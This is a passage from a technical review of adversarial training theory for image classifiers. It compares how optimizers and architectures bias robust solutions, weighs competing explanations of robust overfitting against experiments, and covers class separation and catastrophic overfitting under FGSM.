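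$$\frac{\|w^*\|_1\big(X_\infty\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon\big)}{\sqrt n}\ \ (r=1),\qquad \frac{\|w^*\|_2\big(X_2+\varepsilon\sqrt d\big)}{\sqrt n}\ \ (r=2),$$

where X∞ and X₂ are the largest ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of the inputs.

The published statement requires only that w* give every perturbed example a positive score. It should require w* to be long enough that these scores are at least 1, because the proof uses that condition. Without it, shrinking the inputs and ε together could make these bounds arbitrarily small without changing the classification problem.

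The comparison then depends on whether the weights and inputs are dense, with d entries of size about 1, or sparse, with only k such entries. The table omits the common factor 1/√n.

| True weights | Inputs | Bound for r = 1 | Bound for r = 2 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√log d + εd | d + εd | ℓ2 slightly at ε = 0, then similar |
| Sparse | Dense | k√log d + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) | ℓ1 at every ε |
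| Dense | Sparse | d√log d + εd | √(kd) + εd | ℓ2 at every ε |
| Sparse | Sparse | k√log d + εk | k + ε√(kd) | Similar at ε = 0, then ℓ1 |

Matching the optimizer to the dual norm isn't always best. With dense weights and sparse inputs, ℓ2 is better even though the attack is ℓ∞. The ℓ1 norm of dense weights is √d times their ℓ2 norm, so the √d factor in the ℓ2 bound is no disadvantage. Sparse inputs have a small ℓ2 norm, which makes the first term much smaller.

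When both are sparse, the better norm depends on the attack strength ε. For d = 512 and k = 4, the bound is about 10 + 4ε for ℓ1 and 4 + 45ε for the other norm, so ℓ1 has the lower bound when ε is above about 0.15.

These bounds can suggest how the norms compare, but they don't predict error rates. With dense weights and inputs, d = 512 and n = 1,024, even the smaller bound is 16 at ε = 0, while an error rate can't exceed 1. A smaller bound also doesn't guarantee a lower error, so the comparison needs experiments.

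### Getting an ℓ1 preference from gradient descent

Changing the architecture can have the same effect as changing the optimizer. A diagonal linear network computes the score ⟨β,x⟩, but builds each weight from two parameters:

$$\beta_j=a_j^2-b_j^2 .$$

It can represent exactly the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model. Under training by gradient descent, however, it tends towards different ones.

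Lv and Zhu's theorem applies because the network is homogeneous. If the robust loss goes to zero, gradient flow approaches a KKT point of the problem that minimizes ‖a‖₂² + ‖b‖₂² while keeping every worst-case score at least 1. For a given weight β_j, the smallest possible value of a_j² + b_j² is |β_j|, reached by setting one of the two parameters to zero and the other to √|β_j|. Summing over the coordinates gives ‖β‖₁.

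For example, the weight vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have an ℓ2 length of 5, so gradient descent on an ordinary linear model favors neither if both give the same worst-case scores. In the diagonal network, the shortest parameter vectors that produce them have squared lengths of 5 and 7, respectively, so gradient descent favors (5, 0).

The preference depends on how the layers connect. Vardi and colleagues list earlier results for ordinary training. In a diagonal network with m layers, the parameters with the smallest norm minimize the sum of |β_j|^(2/m), which favors few nonzero coordinates even more strongly when m is above 2. Linear convolutional networks with full-size filters minimize the same quantity for the Fourier coefficients of β, so they favor weights made up of few frequencies.

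The results above describe the best solution of the constrained problem, but nobody has proved that adversarial training of a diagonal network always reaches it. A KKT point can be much worse. For instance, with one positive example at (1, 2) and no attack, the solution a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) gives β = (1, 0) and a score of 1. It satisfies the KKT conditions because the gradient for a₂ is proportional to a₂, which is zero. Yet β = (0, 1/2) reaches the same score with half the ℓ1 norm. The first solution isn't even a local optimum, because raising a₂ slightly and lowering a₁ to keep the score at 1 shortens the parameter vector. Gradient flow gets stuck at this solution if a₂ and b₂ both start at exactly zero.

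Vardi and colleagues proved, for ordinary training, that a KKT point of a two-layer diagonal network is a global optimum if no hidden neuron has a weight of zero. But the network ignores an input coordinate by setting its neuron's weight to zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover the sparse solutions that make the architecture attractive. Tsilivis and colleagues believe an existing proof for ordinary training can be extended to show global optimality on robustly separable data. In their simulations, they started every parameter at about 0.00003, which avoids the problem in the example.

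### Simulations with 512 coordinates

The simulations compared coordinate descent, gradient descent and a diagonal network trained by gradient descent. The inputs had 512 coordinates, the training sets had 64 to 1,024 examples, and a randomly drawn w* determined the labels. For each training set, the team ran coordinate descent on the clean data to estimate γ∞, then set ε to a fraction of that estimate. They measured the robust generalization gap, robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy at the training radius. Training accuracy was 100% in nearly all runs, so the gap is essentially the robust test error.

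With dense weights and dense inputs, the three methods did about equally well without perturbations. With perturbations of half γ∞, the two ℓ1 methods, coordinate descent and the diagonal network, were far ahead of gradient descent, by more than 20 percentage points on small training sets. The bounds had suggested only that ℓ1 and ℓ2 would be similar here. With dense inputs and an average of four nonzero true weights, the ℓ1 methods were ahead even on clean data, and their lead grew with perturbations of a quarter of γ∞. With dense weights and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent did no better than gradient descent even with perturbations, as the bounds had suggested.

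Averaged over training set sizes, coordinate descent's advantage grew as ε increased from zero to a quarter of γ∞. It shrank at larger ε, where the two methods converge to more similar solutions.

Part of this growth comes from the test rather than the training, because the team tested the ordinarily trained classifiers on clean examples and the adversarially trained ones on perturbed examples. In the limit, coordinate descent maximizes the same ℓ∞ margin under both kinds of training, while adversarial training moves the gradient descent solution closer to the one with the largest ℓ∞ margin. If the team had also attacked the ordinarily trained classifiers, it would probably have found a large gap between the two methods there too. The results are good evidence that the ℓ2 bias of gradient descent hurts ℓ∞ robustness, but not that adversarial training makes this bias worse.

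Greater robustness could also come with lower clean accuracy. On dense data with ε at half of γ∞, gradient descent had higher clean test accuracy than coordinate descent but did worse under attack. Coordinate descent is also hard to use in practice. It changes only one weight per step, and the team had trouble running it at large radii, even on linear models.

In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) replaced the loose bounds with exact formulas. They let n and d grow together at a fixed ratio, with uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, and added an explicit penalty on a chosen norm of w to the robust loss. They split the robust error into the clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but an attack can flip.

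For a given angle between w and the true weights, the boundary error depends on the attack only through

$$\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The ratio's numerator is how far an attack can lower a score, and its denominator is the typical size of a score on Gaussian inputs. A penalty on the dual norm ‖w‖p* keeps the ratio small. When examples were scarce, the choice of norm mattered more as the perturbations grew, and penalizing the dual norm could improve both robustness and clean accuracy. This result supports the simulations without relying on upper bounds, but it applies to an explicit penalty, which matches an optimizer's implicit bias only on separable data as the penalty goes to zero.

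### Sign descent in neural networks

For neural networks, Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent, because networks were too hard to train with coordinate descent. Their first experiment used ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no bias terms, trained to tell 2s from 7s on 250 MNIST images. The attack was ten-step ℓ∞ PGD. Both optimizers used the full training set at each step and a step size of 10⁻⁵.

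Without perturbations, gradient descent and sign descent had similar test accuracy. At ε = 0.2, both reached 100% robust training accuracy, but robust test accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher with sign descent, averaged over three runs. Only gradient descent showed robust overfitting.

The second experiment trained convolutional networks with bias terms on all ten digits, using training sets of 100 to 10,000 images and radii up to 0.4. This time gradient descent did better than sign descent. The difference generally grew with larger radii and smaller training sets, reaching several percentage points.

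Both experiments suggest that the optimizer matters more when the task is harder, but the linear theory doesn't explain which optimizer does better. In a linear model, sign descent favors a small ℓ∞ norm of the weights, which is a poor match for ℓ∞ perturbations and gave the smallest margin in the two-point example. Yet sign descent did best in the first experiment. In a network, the optimizer's norm applies to the parameters of all layers together, and the diagonal network shows how much the architecture can change that norm's effect on the classifier.

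There was also no theorem for these networks. Tsilivis and colleagues called their expectation about sign descent in homogeneous networks "a leap of faith". *Flavors of Margin* later proved the result for ordinary training, but not for adversarial training. Neither result covers the convolutional networks, because they have bias terms.

### Adam and Muon in adversarial training

Larger experiments have since compared the optimizers that practitioners use. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and Muon. The table gives the robust test error of the best and last checkpoints after training with ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 8/255.

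| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 54.2% to 58.3% | 60.4% to 61.4% | 56.1% to 56.3% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 55.9% to 62.8% | 57.5% to 58.6% | 53.3% to 56.2% |
| Wide ResNet-34-20 | 58.9% to 60.8% | 57.4% to 59.1% | 53.4% to 53.2% |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 69.0% to 73.9% | 87.9% to 87.1% | 69.6% to 80.1% |
| ViT-L (larger transformer) | 65.7% to 74.4% | 87.2% to 93.9% | 68.2% to 77.0% |

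Muon had the lowest error on both Wide ResNets, and SGD had the lowest best-checkpoint error on the other three networks. AdamW nearly failed on the transformers. Robust overfitting appeared with every optimizer, though its size varied widely. In one run, a Wide ResNet-34-20 was trained with Muon against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations, and its accuracy under ℓ1 attack fell from 47.7% at the best checkpoint to 11.1% at the last.

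These differences don't isolate the effect of implicit bias. SGD did worse on the Wide ResNets than on the much smaller PreActResNet-18, whereas Rice and colleagues found that wider networks had lower robust error. This suggests that SGD was poorly tuned on the larger networks. On ImageNet, SGD had 22.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack at the best checkpoint, compared with 19.0% for Muon, and Yan and colleagues say that Muon needs more tuning there.

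Their theory doesn't identify a limit either. It shows that Muon with weight decay λ keeps the largest singular value of each weight matrix below about 1/λ if it starts below that bound. With their λ of 0.0005, the bound is 2,000 per layer, which is far too high to guarantee useful robustness once the bounds for all layers are multiplied together.

They also tried sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes each gradient after moving the weights slightly towards higher loss. On the Wide ResNet-34-10, SAM's best robust error was 53.9%, slightly higher than Muon's, but its final error was 53.8%, with no overfitting.

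*Generalist++* (2025) also found Adam a poor fit for adversarial training. The method trains separate learners on clean and perturbed images and combines them. Replacing SGD with Adam for a learner on perturbed images noticeably lowered robustness. Using Adam only for the clean learner gave the best overall balance.

*Watch Your Step* (2026) shows that, under ordinary training of homogeneous models, whether Adam's bias resembles that of sign descent depends on how the step size changes over time. In one regime, Adam instead favors a small weighted ℓ2 norm, with weights that depend on the path training has taken. It is therefore risky to explain Adam's results by its resemblance to sign descent, whose limit is known for linear classifiers.

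## 2021 to 2026: Whether margin theory explains robust overfitting

Margin theory would explain robust overfitting if the robust max-margin direction, which linear classifiers approach late in training, did worse on new examples than a classifier from earlier in training. This happens in some linear models, even when every label is correct, but in others the max-margin direction is close to the best possible one. Deep networks start to overfit earlier than this explanation predicts, and experiments from 2026 suggest that the cause is instead a small set of hard training images.

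### Overfitting in a linear model without noise

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) give the clearest case for the margin explanation in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. Their inputs have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the label is the sign of the first coordinate, so the best classifier has weights (1, 0, …, 0). They trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples with 8,000 coordinates each, using ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 0.1. Training reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but continuing well past that point raised both the clean and the robust error on new examples. Stopping early or adding a ridge penalty λ‖w‖₂² to the robust loss gave a better classifier.

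The benefit of the penalty is surprising, because the penalized solution approaches the same robust max-margin direction as λ shrinks to zero. If a preference for small ℓ2 norm were the problem, a larger penalty should make it worse. But a large penalty also keeps the scores small, and for small scores the logistic loss is almost a straight line. Training then maximizes the average worst score instead of the lowest one:

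$$\frac1n\sum_i y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

For a w of fixed ℓ2 length, the best direction on the training set is the average of the vectors yx, with every entry moved towards zero by ε and set to zero if it would cross. In this experiment, the first entry of the average is about 0.8, and the others are sampling noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Moving them all by 0.1 leaves 0.7 in the first entry and sets all but about a dozen of the other 7,999 to zero. The result is only about 3 degrees from the best direction for the underlying distribution.

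Maximizing the lowest score produces a different classifier from the best one. The best classifier has an average clean score of 0.8, but its lowest clean score among 1,000 examples is about 0.001, and perturbations of 0.1 can push about 8% of the examples across the true boundary. To classify those examples correctly, training has to add multiples of them to w. Each has random entries in nearly all 8,000 coordinates, so adding them raises the ℓ1 norm of w and the damage that an ℓ∞ attack can do to new examples. In the simulations, the robust error closely followed the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm.

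Perturbations that cross the true boundary act like wrong labels, which could have caused the overfitting. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with perturbations that don't change the first coordinate. The robust error was similar and the overfitting remained. They also derived exact formulas for the error as n and d grow together and the radius shrinks like 1/√d. When they solved these numerically, they found the same benefit from the ridge penalty, but they left a proof for early stopping to future work.

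Flipping some training labels gave the most direct evidence that the limit itself does the damage. A few flips left the data robustly separable. Once there were enough to prevent that, no max-margin solution existed, and the robust error of unpenalized training went down. (Training with the best ridge penalty was still better at every noise level.)

This linear model differs from deep networks in two ways. Its robust error rises after training has fitted every perturbed example, whereas the ResNet-18 of Wu and colleagues started to overfit long before it had fitted them all. Its clean error also rises, whereas on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations, the clean error of deep networks fell slightly.

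### Exact fits in regression

Donhauser and colleagues also found an exact formula for linear regression without noise. They trained on clean data and attacked new examples with ℓ2 perturbations that leave the true answer unchanged. The error in the learned weights w has a part parallel to the true weights and a part perpendicular to them. Clean error counts both parts equally, but error under attack counts the perpendicular part more heavily. A ridge penalty shrinks the perpendicular part faster than it increases the parallel part, so some penalty helps once attacks are strong enough.

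For true weights of length 1 and ε = 0.4, the formula gives these squared errors:

| Coordinates per example | Clean error, exact fit | Robust error, exact fit | Robust error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.09 | Just under 1 |

Always predicting zero gives an error of exactly 1, so with eight coordinates per example, the best penalty helps mainly by pushing the model's predictions close to zero. The penalty does reduce error, but the effect is small in the first case and of little use in the second.

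Xing, Song and Cheng (2020) proved in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* that, for regression with noise, the failure is more extreme when the number of coordinates d is much larger than the number of examples n. Adversarial training drives the robust training loss towards zero, but the robust test loss approaches that of always predicting zero. The weights that fit the data are very short, with a squared length proportional to n/d, so attacks barely change the predictions, but the predictions on new inputs are close to zero.

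This result can't explain why adversarial training overfits when ordinary training doesn't, because ordinary training fails in the same way. In a simulation with 20 examples and 1,000 coordinates, the test loss stalled at ε = 0, which is ordinary training, as well as at 0.01 and 0.1. Xing and colleagues distinguish this failure from the one Rice and colleagues found, and recommend an ℓ1 penalty, which provably works when the true weights are sparse and the inputs uncorrelated. In a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a small ℓ1 penalty raised robust accuracy from 50.3% to 54.3%. When Rice and colleagues tested an ℓ1 penalty, it did worse than early stopping.

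Noise in the training data can also make an exact fit vulnerable to attack. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that this can happen to the shortest exact fit after ordinary training, even when its clean error goes to zero. But such results cover one particular fit, and *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that they left open whether other exact fits do better.

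### When fitting every label does no harm

For other data, the robust max-margin direction generalizes well. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) studies data in which each input is a signal yμ plus random noise and a few labels are wrong. Wang, Zhang and Arora later used the same data model for networks. The paper proves that adversarial training can fit all the labels, including the wrong ones, and still reach a robust test error close to the share of wrong labels. Its bound on this error improves as training continues.

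A calculation with 100 examples shows how this is possible. Each example has 20,000 coordinates, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, μ has length 10, and ten of the labels are wrong. The vector w is the sum of the vectors yx, which is the direction after one gradient step from zero. The table gives typical scores per unit length of w.

| Example | Clean score | After an ℓ2 attack of size 1 |
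|---|---|---|
| Training example, correct label | 17.2 | 16.2 |
| Training example, wrong label | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| New example, correct label | 4.9 | 3.9 |

Scores have a standard deviation of about 1 across examples. The classifier therefore fits all 100 training labels under attack and also gets almost every correctly labeled new example right. A mislabeled example does little harm because its noise is nearly perpendicular to every new input. An attacker would need an ℓ2 perturbation of length 141 to copy that noise onto a new input.

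ℓ∞ attacks are more dangerous here. For the same w, an attack of radius ε lowers every score by about 113ε. At ε = 0.05 the drop is 5.6, which flips most new examples but leaves typical mislabeled training examples fitted.

The theorem of Chen, Cao and Gu has matching conditions. The number of coordinates d must exceed a constant times both n² log n and n‖μ‖². For the robust error to approach the share of wrong labels as d grows, the length of μ must grow faster than d^(1/4) but no faster than √d. If p is above 2, the radius must also be at most of order ‖μ‖₂/d^(1/p*). The theorem covers only finite p, but simulations with 50 examples and 10% wrong labels gave similar results for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. When the length of μ grew like d^0.3 or d^0.4, the robust error fell to about 10% as d grew. When the length grew like d^0.2, the error first fell and then rose.

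Wang, Zhang and Arora extended the result to two-layer networks with ℓ2 perturbations. Their guarantee for new examples requires ε to be below a constant times ‖μ‖²√(n/d). They proved that once ε reaches ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least one half, because the attack can erase the signal. In their experiments with 100 examples and 500 to 1,500 coordinates, the training loss went to zero while the robust test error approached 10%, the share of wrong labels. The theorem requires d to be larger than n², which is 10,000 in these experiments, so harmless overfitting can also occur outside the conditions of the proof.

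They also question the linear result because Chen, Cao and Gu never showed that training reaches a small robust training error. That objection is weak because Chen, Cao and Gu assume that ε is below the ℓp margin, and training that converges to the robust max-margin direction on such data eventually fits every perturbed example.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* reaches a similar conclusion for simplified transformers, again only when the signal is strong enough and the perturbation radius is moderate. Fitting every perturbed example is therefore not harmful in itself. CIFAR-10 is far from these settings, so the theorems don't predict what happens there.

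### Memorizing hard examples

Adversarial training teaches a network to assign perturbed images their original labels with full confidence, even when an image is near the border between two classes and the perturbation may have made its class uncertain. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that networks overfit by memorizing such labels.

The first experiment tested whether networks have the capacity to fit random labels under adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with completely random labels and ε = 8/255, a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy. Plain PGD training failed, but it succeeded when training started with the clean loss and gradually switched to the robust one, so the obstacle was unstable gradients rather than a lack of capacity. As the share of random labels increased, the gap between training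 and test accuracy grew steadily until training stopped converging. A penalty on overconfident predictions removed most of the robust overfitting.

For memorization to explain normal runs, hard images with correct labels must act like mislabeled ones. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung tested this on CIFAR-10. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks with six training methods and ten random seeds, then attacked each at its most robust epoch. All 60 ResNet-18s misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images and correctly classified another 21,899. The number of images that every network misclassified was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 but only 1,559 for a Wide ResNet-34-10, so which images are hard depends on the network.

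Lee and Chung then built training sets from the easy images and replaced up to 20% of them with hard ones. As the share of hard images rose, plain PGD training produced networks with lower accuracy on attacked test images and a wider gap between robust training and test accuracy. Swapping images also removes useful data, but that is unlikely to be the main cause, because a network that learned from the output probabilities of a suitable teacher network kept its robust test accuracy stable even with 20% hard images. It did so by leaving some of its training images unfitted.

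The teacher's confidence on the hard images seems to matter most. Across five methods of learning from a teacher, networks with a confident teacher lost an average of 7.2 points of robust test accuracy between their best and last epochs, compared with 0.5 points for networks with an uncertain teacher. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the swapped images, because the two teachers also differed in other ways.

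Lee and Chung also proved that a few hard examples can be enough. Their two-layer network can detect one robust feature but not another, and a handful of training examples, at most of order log d, carry only the feature that it can't detect. Training proceeds in two stages:

1. The network learns the detectable feature, and the gradients from the easy examples fade.
2. The hard examples still have large gradients, so the network eventually fits at least one of them through its random noise.

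Without hard examples, the second stage never happens and the robust error on new examples goes to zero. When there are hard examples, the robust error ends up at one half or more, even on new examples that carry the detectable feature, because an attacker can add the memorized noise to any input.

This differs from harmless overfitting in the size of the attack. Lee and Chung assume an ℓ∞ radius larger than the typical noise in each coordinate, so an attacker can copy an entire noise pattern. In the example with 20,000 coordinates, by contrast, copying the noise would take an ℓ2 perturbation 141 times the allowed size. But Lee and Chung's training attack changes only the patch that contains the feature, while their test attack can change the whole input, so the network never trains against the attack that defeats it. Real adversarial training would at least attempt to do so.

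Memorized noise could also explain why networks do well on clean images while overfitting under attack. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) starts from the gap between clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is above 80%, and robust test accuracy, which is about 50%. In the paper's analysis, as Wang, Zhang and Arora summarize it, each image has one patch with a meaningful signal among patches of noise, and a network that can memorize the noise overfits. Clean test images don't contain the memorized noise, so memorizing it does little harm until an attacker adds it to the image.

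*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also finds that adversarial training learns hard examples mainly by memorizing them, and that these examples become harder to learn as the radius grows. An earlier paper, *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seems to conflict with this. It reports that strong attacks leave many training examples with large losses, while weak attacks leave mostly small losses. Yet its ablation experiments traced the overfitting to some of the examples with small losses. The two findings may be compatible, because a hard example also has a small loss once the network has memorized it.

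### Unstable training and changing data

Another explanation is based on the kinks in the robust loss. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model, and stability limits the gap between training and test loss. Dong and colleagues showed that the gradient of the robust loss can differ by up to 2εK between two almost identical sets of weights, where K measures how quickly the gradient changes with the input. If two training runs differ in only one example, then once their weights differ at all, each step of size η can push the weights another 2ηεK apart, for a total of 2ηεKT over T steps.

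Xiao and colleagues used stability to bound the gap between robust training and test loss, and *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) adds information about the data distribution. Its bounds grow with the perturbation radius and cover ordinary training when the radius is zero. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with a constant step size, overfitting was faster at larger radii, which fits these bounds.

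Other measurements fit the argument poorly. The term 2ηεKT doesn't shrink as the number of examples grows, but extra data can remove robust overfitting. The term also grows with the total of the step sizes, so cutting the step size should slow the overfitting. But *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) reports that, with ε = 8/255, cutting the step size at epoch 100 by larger factors, up to 20, led to steadily more robust overfitting. Even without these conflicts, an upper bound on the gap can't show that the gap has to be large.

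*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* describes training as a contest between the network and the attack. Smaller steps let the network fit the perturbed images so closely that the attack can't stop it from memorizing features that don't generalize to test images. Overfitting is slight or absent at small radii, where there are few such features to memorize. It is also milder above about 10/255, where the attack is strong enough to prevent memorization.

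Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, study the perturbed images used for training, which change with each update to the network. They found that as robust overfitting occurs, the perturbed data become harder to generalize from, and they bounded the generalization error with a property of the perturbations that they call local dispersion. But the perturbations depend on the network, so harder data could be a result of overfitting as well as a cause.

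### How the predictions compare

The table sets what each explanation implies against measurements in deep networks.

| Explanation | When overfitting starts | Wrong labels | Larger radius | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin limit | After training fits every perturbed example | Not needed, and enough of them can reduce it | Worse, until the data are no longer separable | Should help |
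| Memorized hard examples | After training fits the easy examples | Worse | Worse, until the network can't memorize | Delays it |
| Unstable training | Grows with the total of the step sizes | No direct effect | Always worse | Does not shrink the term from gradient jumps |
| Changing perturbed data | As the perturbed data get harder | Matter only if they make the data harder | No effect at radius 0 | Should help for any fixed distribution |
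| Measured in deep networks | Often with many training images still misclassified, and sooner with small steps | Larger gap between training and test accuracy | Worse up to about 8/255, milder above 10/255 | Can remove it |

Memorization fits the measurements best. It explains why overfitting can begin while a network still misclassifies many training images under attack, and why repeating the same images does so much damage. In Lee and Chung's theorem, the time needed to memorize noise grows in proportion to the number of training examples, which agrees with the experiments on generated images.

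The max-margin explanation roughly accounts for the effects of radius and data on robust overfitting, but not for its timing. It could still matter late in runs that fit nearly all their training data. For example, the Wide ResNet that Dong and colleagues trained without data augmentation or weight decay reached almost 100% robust training accuracy on the true labels.

The usual step-size schedule makes the timing problem worse. The limit theorems for networks mostly describe gradient flow, in which training time is the sum of the step sizes. A typical CIFAR-10 run uses a step size of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. Measured as step size times epochs, the first 100 epochs last 10 units and the last 100 only 0.55. The directions in these theorems change with the logarithm of time, so they should hardly move in the last 100 epochs, yet the Wide ResNet of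 Rice and colleagues overfitted during that period. Smaller steps also reduce the random variation between batches, which may let a network fit examples that it couldn't fit reliably with larger steps. Gradient flow has no such variation, so theorems about it can't account for this effect.

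## How far the theory reaches trained deep networks as of December 2026

Practice also departs from the limit theorems in ways other than step sizes and training time. The network that leads the CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its training recipe breaks nearly every assumption of the theorems.

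| The theorems assume | The recipe uses |
|---|---|
| The attack finds the worst perturbation | Ten PGD steps of size 2/255, with ε = 8/255 |
| A loss that keeps falling as the scores grow | The TRADES loss with smoothed labels, plus weight decay |
| A homogeneous network | A Wide ResNet with SiLU activations |
| Very small steps on the whole training set | Momentum and step sizes of up to 0.3, on batches of 1,024 or 2,048 images |
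| Unlimited training on a fixed set of examples | 300 million different generated images |

Label smoothing alone puts a network outside the theory, because the margin theorems describe weights that grow forever and label smoothing gives the scores a finite optimum. With ten classes, for example, it might replace a target of 100% cat with about 91% for cat and 1% for each of the other nine classes. The loss is then lowest when the score for cat exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5, and a larger lead raises the loss.

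The SiLU activation, z/(1 + e^(−z)), is not homogeneous. Doubling z from 1 to 2 more than doubles the output, from 0.73 to 1.76.

Training also stops far short of the limit the theory describes. A run on 100 million images in batches of 2,048 takes about 49,000 steps. Even for a linear classifier, whose error in direction shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, halving the error left at that point would take about 2.4 billion steps.

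Large steps may be the least serious departure from the theory's assumptions, at least for linear classifiers. Feng and Paudice proved that every constant step size leads these classifiers to the same limit, but nobody has proved this for networks.

### Whether the classes are far enough apart

If two images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, some image lies within ε of both, so no classifier can get both right under attack. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

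| Dataset | ε | Distance needed (2ε) | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure for training images leaves out three of the 73,257 examples: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases. Apart from these, the classes are far enough apart for the usual perturbation radii. This separation is a much weaker property than robust separability, which requires a single linear classifier to separate the classes.

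Yang and colleagues then prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. It assigns each input to the class with the closest member. An attack that moves an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the prediction doesn't change.

A "class" here means every image of that kind that could occur, and no training set contains them all. The measurements show that test images are far from training images of other classes, but not that they are close to training images of their own class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution, and leave open how to train such a network.

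*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) presents a "No Free Robustness" theorem about the difference between a robust classifier existing and being learnable. Suppose the first 30 coordinates of an input are each +1 or −1, and a random rule assigns a label to each of the roughly 1.07 billion combinations. A 31st coordinate is tiny, but its sign always equals the label. A linear classifier that uses only the last coordinate classifies all clean data correctly.

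An ℓ∞ attack with a radius below 1 can erase the last coordinate but can't flip any of the others, so a classifier that applies the rule is perfectly robust. But a million training examples give the labels of at most 0.1% of the combinations, and on the rest no learning method can do better than guessing. This shows that distance between classes doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned from the available data. Real images are much less arbitrary, so the example doesn't show that learning one is impossible on CIFAR-10.

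### Whether training fits every perturbed example

The margin theorems for networks also require the network to classify every perturbed training example correctly. Yang and colleagues came close to this on MNIST, where the larger of their two networks reached 99.95% robust training accuracy. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was about 93% on the training set and 43.5% on the test set. On Restricted ImageNet, it was about 90% on the training set and about 82% on the test set.

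They also tried dropout, which switches off random units during training. The table shows how it changed robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack.

| Dataset and method | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, plain adversarial training | 79.9% to 64.4% | 54.2% to 57.9% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 82.0% to 69.2% | 58.1% to 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 93.5% to 87.1% | 43.5% to 43.1% |
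| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 91.2% to 78.8% | 48.6% to 52.3% |

In three of the four cases, the network with the worse fit to the training set did better on new images. Dropout improved these networks but moved them further from the conditions of the margin theorems.

Yang and colleagues point out another difference from linear models, where making the output change more slowly with the input leads to a larger margin and better results on new data. In their networks, the training methods that produced the smoothest outputs also had the largest gaps between training and test accuracy.

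### Catastrophic overfitting: when the attack is too crude

Training with FGSM can produce a network that withstands FGSM but no stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network this way, and it misclassified every PGD-perturbed test image. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called this failure catastrophic overfitting and found that accuracy under PGD can fall to zero within one epoch, even on training images.

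The accepted explanation comes from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020). FGSM extrapolates from the slope at the original image, so it works only if the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation radius. During the collapse, the loss becomes strongly curved there.

A one-dimensional example shows how this defeats the attack. Suppose that a perturbation δ between −1 and 1 changes an example's score to

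$$s(\delta)=1-8\delta(1-\delta).$$

The clean score is 1, and the slope at δ = 0 is −8. FGSM therefore jumps to δ = 1, where the score is again 1, so the attack fails. PGD with steps of ¼ moves first to δ = ¼, where the score is −0.5, and then to δ = ½, where it is −1. The slope there is zero, so PGD stays at a point that the classifier misclassifies. Training on FGSM examples never evaluates the loss at that point, so it doesn't penalize the dip in the score.

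This behavior is compatible with the KKT theorem of Lv and Zhu, whose constraints apply only to the perturbed examples that the training attack finds. In the example, the constraint requires a score of at least 1 at δ = 1, and the network meets it exactly. (The proof itself doesn't cover FGSM on ReLU networks, where the perturbation can jump.)

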